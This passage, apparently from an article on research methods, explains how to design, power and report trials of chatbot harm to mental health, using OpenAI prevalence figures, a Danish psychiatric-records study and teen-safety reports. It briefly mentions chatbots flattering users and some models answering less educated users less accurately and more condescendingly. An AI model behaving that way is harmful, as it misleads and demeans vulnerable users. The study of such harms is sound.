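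It is hard to keep a control group from using chatbots, since about half of American adults already use one. Suppose that 30% of the control group use a chatbot anyway, and 10% of the people who are given one never open it. The two groups then differ in use by only 60 percentage points, and an effect of −0.30 will look like roughly −0.18. Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting people who don't yet discuss personal problems with a chatbot, and by asking all participants what they used during the trial.

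Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their 2,028 participants to the end of their month-long British trial. That is good for a study with a conversation every weekday, but more than 200 people still left, which is about the total number of less skilled people in a random sample of that size.

Tracing dropouts is easier if participants have already provided a relative's phone number and permission to consult their medical records. Researchers can also trace a random sample of dropouts instead of everyone. If 100 less skilled chatbot users stop answering, researchers could pick 25 at random, phone and visit until they have reached nearly all 25, and count each as four people. These 25 would represent the missing 100 better than 40 people who answered a reminder email, because the 40 would have selected themselves.

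### Randomising both the training and the chatbot

To test whether skill itself matters, researchers have to teach it to randomly chosen people. After treating the man who had taken magic mushrooms, Shah and Morrin called for research on teaching patients to appraise AI output critically.

A factorial design can test training and the chatbot together. Researchers randomly assign each person to training or no training and, separately, to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a guided one. The guided chatbot asks for missing facts and states the most dangerous possibility first. The table shows invented results for less skilled people, in standard deviations of wellbeing compared with people who had neither training nor a chatbot.

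| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Guided chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Training adds 0.20 with the ordinary chatbot but only 0.05 with the guided one. Switching untrained people to the guided chatbot adds 0.30 without requiring them to learn anything, so in this example the developer could prevent more harm than a teacher. The groups without a chatbot show whether training affects wellbeing by itself, for example because people enjoy the class.

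This design makes good use of participants because each person counts in more than one comparison. Kirk and colleagues randomised the version of the AI, the topic, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. That made 20 combinations (5 × 2 × 2) with about 100 people in each, but the comparison between an AI with memory and one without had about 1,000 people on each side. Memory made no difference to how much people liked the AI.

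Comparisons within a single version need far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.20 benefit of training with the ordinary chatbot, researchers would need about 390 less skilled people in each of the six groups, or about 2,350 in total.

### Harms too rare or too late for a trial

If a chatbot causes psychosis in one user in 1,500, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about an even chance of including no cases. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to show that a chatbot had doubled a risk from 0.07% to 0.14%.

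Other harms develop over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep or withdrawing from other people. Researchers can watch for these earlier signs by asking participants about sleep and friends every week, and can contact them again after a year. For the rarest harms, researchers need information from sources other than trials.

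OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, based on the figure of more than 800 million in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
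| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a higher number of weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new percentages.

OpenAI warned that such rare signs are hard to measure. Suppose 0.07% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.16% of users, and about six in ten of those would be false alarms.

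Weekly figures also can't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly share would be 0.07%, but if different people showed them each week, it would be 3.6%.

OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, but it did not say how many are, for instance, new to AI or already ill. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the risk for less skilled or more vulnerable users. The company also had no comparison group, so its figures include people who showed signs of a problem whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

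Conversation data can at least show how conversations go wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, and found that the risk grew as the conversation went on in most of the patterns it identified. Outsiders can also study such data without identifying anyone. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce released a privacy-preserving dataset, produced with help from OpenAI and Anthropic, on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. But researchers would still need to find out what happened to the users afterwards.

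According to Aarhus University's *New research*, researchers in Denmark searched notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of these, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, most often worsened delusions (11 patients) or suicidal thoughts and self-harm (6). The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness.

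The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the 54,000 whose records the researchers searched, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis only by coincidence. This is not the risk of using a chatbot, because most of the 54,000 may never have used one, and the number who did is unknown. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, but notes that estimates for patients are largely absent. If the same range applied to the Danish patients, 38 cases would mean a risk of 0.14% to 0.28%.

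Even that would leave out every case that nobody wrote down. According to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and Søren Østergaard, who leads the research group, thinks such notes increased partly because staff were becoming more aware. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* offers clinicians a way to ask. If clinics put the same questions to all their patients, their records would show how many used chatbots and were fine. Some patients would still not tell their clinicians. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who, before she died, told ChatGPT but not her therapist about her suicidal thoughts.

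**Incident reports.** Incident databases can alert researchers to a harm they hadn't thought of, but they don't show how many people used the chatbot or how many incidents went unreported. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that governments do not require reports of chatbot incidents in general. There are partial exceptions, such as a California law on companion chatbots that calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

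One incident can also cover more than one person. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) records the entire Danish study as a single incident. It adds that chatbot use "directly led" to harm, although the Danish researchers had written that their notes were not evidence of cause and effect.

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles and found it unclear how often most of the proposed harms occur or how much they affect people. Of the 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to written cases and only two studied patients' own conversations with chatbots. Six of the seven articles on AI-related psychosis were conceptual. This lack of evidence is no reason to think that harm is rare, since few researchers have measured it in a way that would show how often it occurs.

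### Is it ethical to enrol people at risk?

Diel and colleagues write that research on harm often cannot ethically use randomised trials, and that they found none. Yet their review cites Fang and colleagues' randomised trial of ChatGPT, which measured loneliness and dependence.

It would be wrong to give someone a chatbot expecting it to make them ill. But excluding vulnerable people from trials doesn't stop them from using chatbots. If researchers turn a man away because he has been suicidal, he can still download the same app and use it without a clinician monitoring him.

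Among people at the highest risk, researchers could recruit only those who already use a chatbot and randomly offer half of them a version designed to be safer. That way, nobody would get a chatbot the researchers believed was worse than their usual one. Trials that include a group without a chatbot could start with people at low risk and admit more vulnerable people only after an independent committee has checked the first results.

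To obtain consent, researchers have to tell participants that chatbots make mistakes and flatter people, but participants who read a clear explanation also learn some of the skill being studied. They may then be safer than ordinary users, so the trial could underestimate harm. Researchers should still give everyone the explanation, in the same words, and publish it with the results.

Someone in a manic episode may be unable to consent or to recognise that they should stop. Participants with a history of mania could decide while they are well whom the researchers should call and when their own access to the chatbot should end. A clinician would need to be on duty to respond to signs of danger. The researchers should test their alerts with dummy accounts before enrolling anyone. If the clinician has to step in, the researchers should count that as a bad outcome, even if the participant feels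 better by the final survey.

The independent committee also needs a rule for stopping the trial, and should apply it to less skilled people separately. For example, the committee might have results for 250 less skilled people with the chatbot and 250 without, and find that 20 of those without it have got much worse. A strict rule requiring p < 0.001 would let the trial continue until 45 of the chatbot users had got much worse. The usual threshold of 0.05 would stop it at 34. If the committee checked five times, the looser rule would mistakenly stop about 7% of trials of a harmless chatbot. That seems acceptable because stopping too early mostly wastes money, which is less serious than making more people ill by stopping too late.

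Ending a trial can hurt participants too. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of a companion chatbot called Soulmate, who compared its shutdown to the death of a loved one. Researchers should tell participants at the start when their access will end, reduce it gradually, and check on them afterwards.

### Does "user skill" blame the user?

Jutla objects that AI literacy shifts blame from companies to users, and the same objection applies to research on user skill. Brisson told Mills Rodrigo that with every new technology, "the first narrative that emerges blames the people" it harms. Psychiatric Times (2025) accuses big technology companies of failing to monitor the harm their chatbots do or report it openly.

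Finding out who gets hurt does not settle who is responsible. If wheelchair users can't enter a library because it has steps, the problem is the steps. Similarly, if people are harmed because a chatbot requires them to know which symptoms matter, researchers can describe that as a fault in the chatbot. Refusing to measure skill would also make the harm easier to hide.

However, the objection holds for some studies. Researchers who test only training users can recommend only that, even if the developer could easily have fixed the chatbot. This is a strong reason to randomise the chatbot's design as well.

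### Protection, privacy and being patronised

Once researchers know who is at risk, a company could try to identify those users and treat them differently. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI already does this with age, automatically giving people its system estimates to be under 18 a version of ChatGPT with extra protections. A company could also try to infer from people's messages whether they are lonely, ill or bad at using AI.

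Many adults would object to that, with good reason. The information is sensitive, and a company might use it to sell them things. The guesses would also often be wrong, since half the people singled out for protection by the 90% accurate test described earlier would be skilled. Those who did lack skill might get worse answers, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that some models were less accurate and more condescending when users appeared less educated.

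Profiling participants in a trial is much easier to defend, because they agree to it and researchers can store the test scores separately from the conversations. The results may also make profiling unnecessary. If a chatbot that asks about missing facts protects less skilled users, the company can give it to everybody without guessing who needs it.

Some protections do require knowing who the user is, and adults can opt in to these. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify in a crisis. This respects people's choices, but those who sign up may be those who already understand the risk, and an isolated person may have nobody to nominate.

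The case for protecting teenagers without asking them is stronger, but only if the protection works. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts. If alerts don't arrive, a family that accepts monitoring gives up some privacy without any benefit.

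### What to report for each group

A trial report should give the results for each skill level, with enough detail for readers to judge them. This invented example has 1,000 people at each level, half of them with the chatbot. Effects are in standard deviations, and the other percentages cover only people who completed the trial.

| | Less skilled | Skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Left before the end, with the chatbot | 22% | 8% |
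| Left before the end, without it | 12% | 7% |
| Effect on wellbeing (95% interval) | −0.30 (−0.44 to −0.16) | +0.20 (0.07 to 0.33) |
| Got much worse, with the chatbot | 12% | 5% |
| Got much worse, without it | 7% | 7% |

The population average would be +0.15 with less skilled people weighted at 10%. The report should also give the difference between the two effects, which is 0.50, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.69. The harm to less skilled people could be even greater, because nearly twice as many of them dropped out with the chatbot as without it.

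Readers also need to know which skill test the researchers used, which cutoff separated the groups, how many people they tested and turned away, and what the group without the chatbot used instead. The report should describe what the researchers learned from the dropouts they traced, and list every serious event by group. Privacy rules can prevent a complete list. The Danish researchers could not publish any count below five, so readers can't tell how many patients' mania may have worsened. In such cases, researchers can combine categories instead of leaving them out.

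Companies should publish comparable figures. OpenAI said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Reporting heavy use alongside the average is useful, but data on how the heavy users were doing would be more useful. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other missing figures, including how many teenagers the age check misses and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

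Finally, results from a small group need careful wording. If a trial included only 200 less skilled people and estimated the effect on them at −0.05, the interval would run from −0.33 to +0.23. The report should say that the chatbot could be doing them considerable harm or considerable good, and should not conclude from the non-significant difference that it is safe for them.
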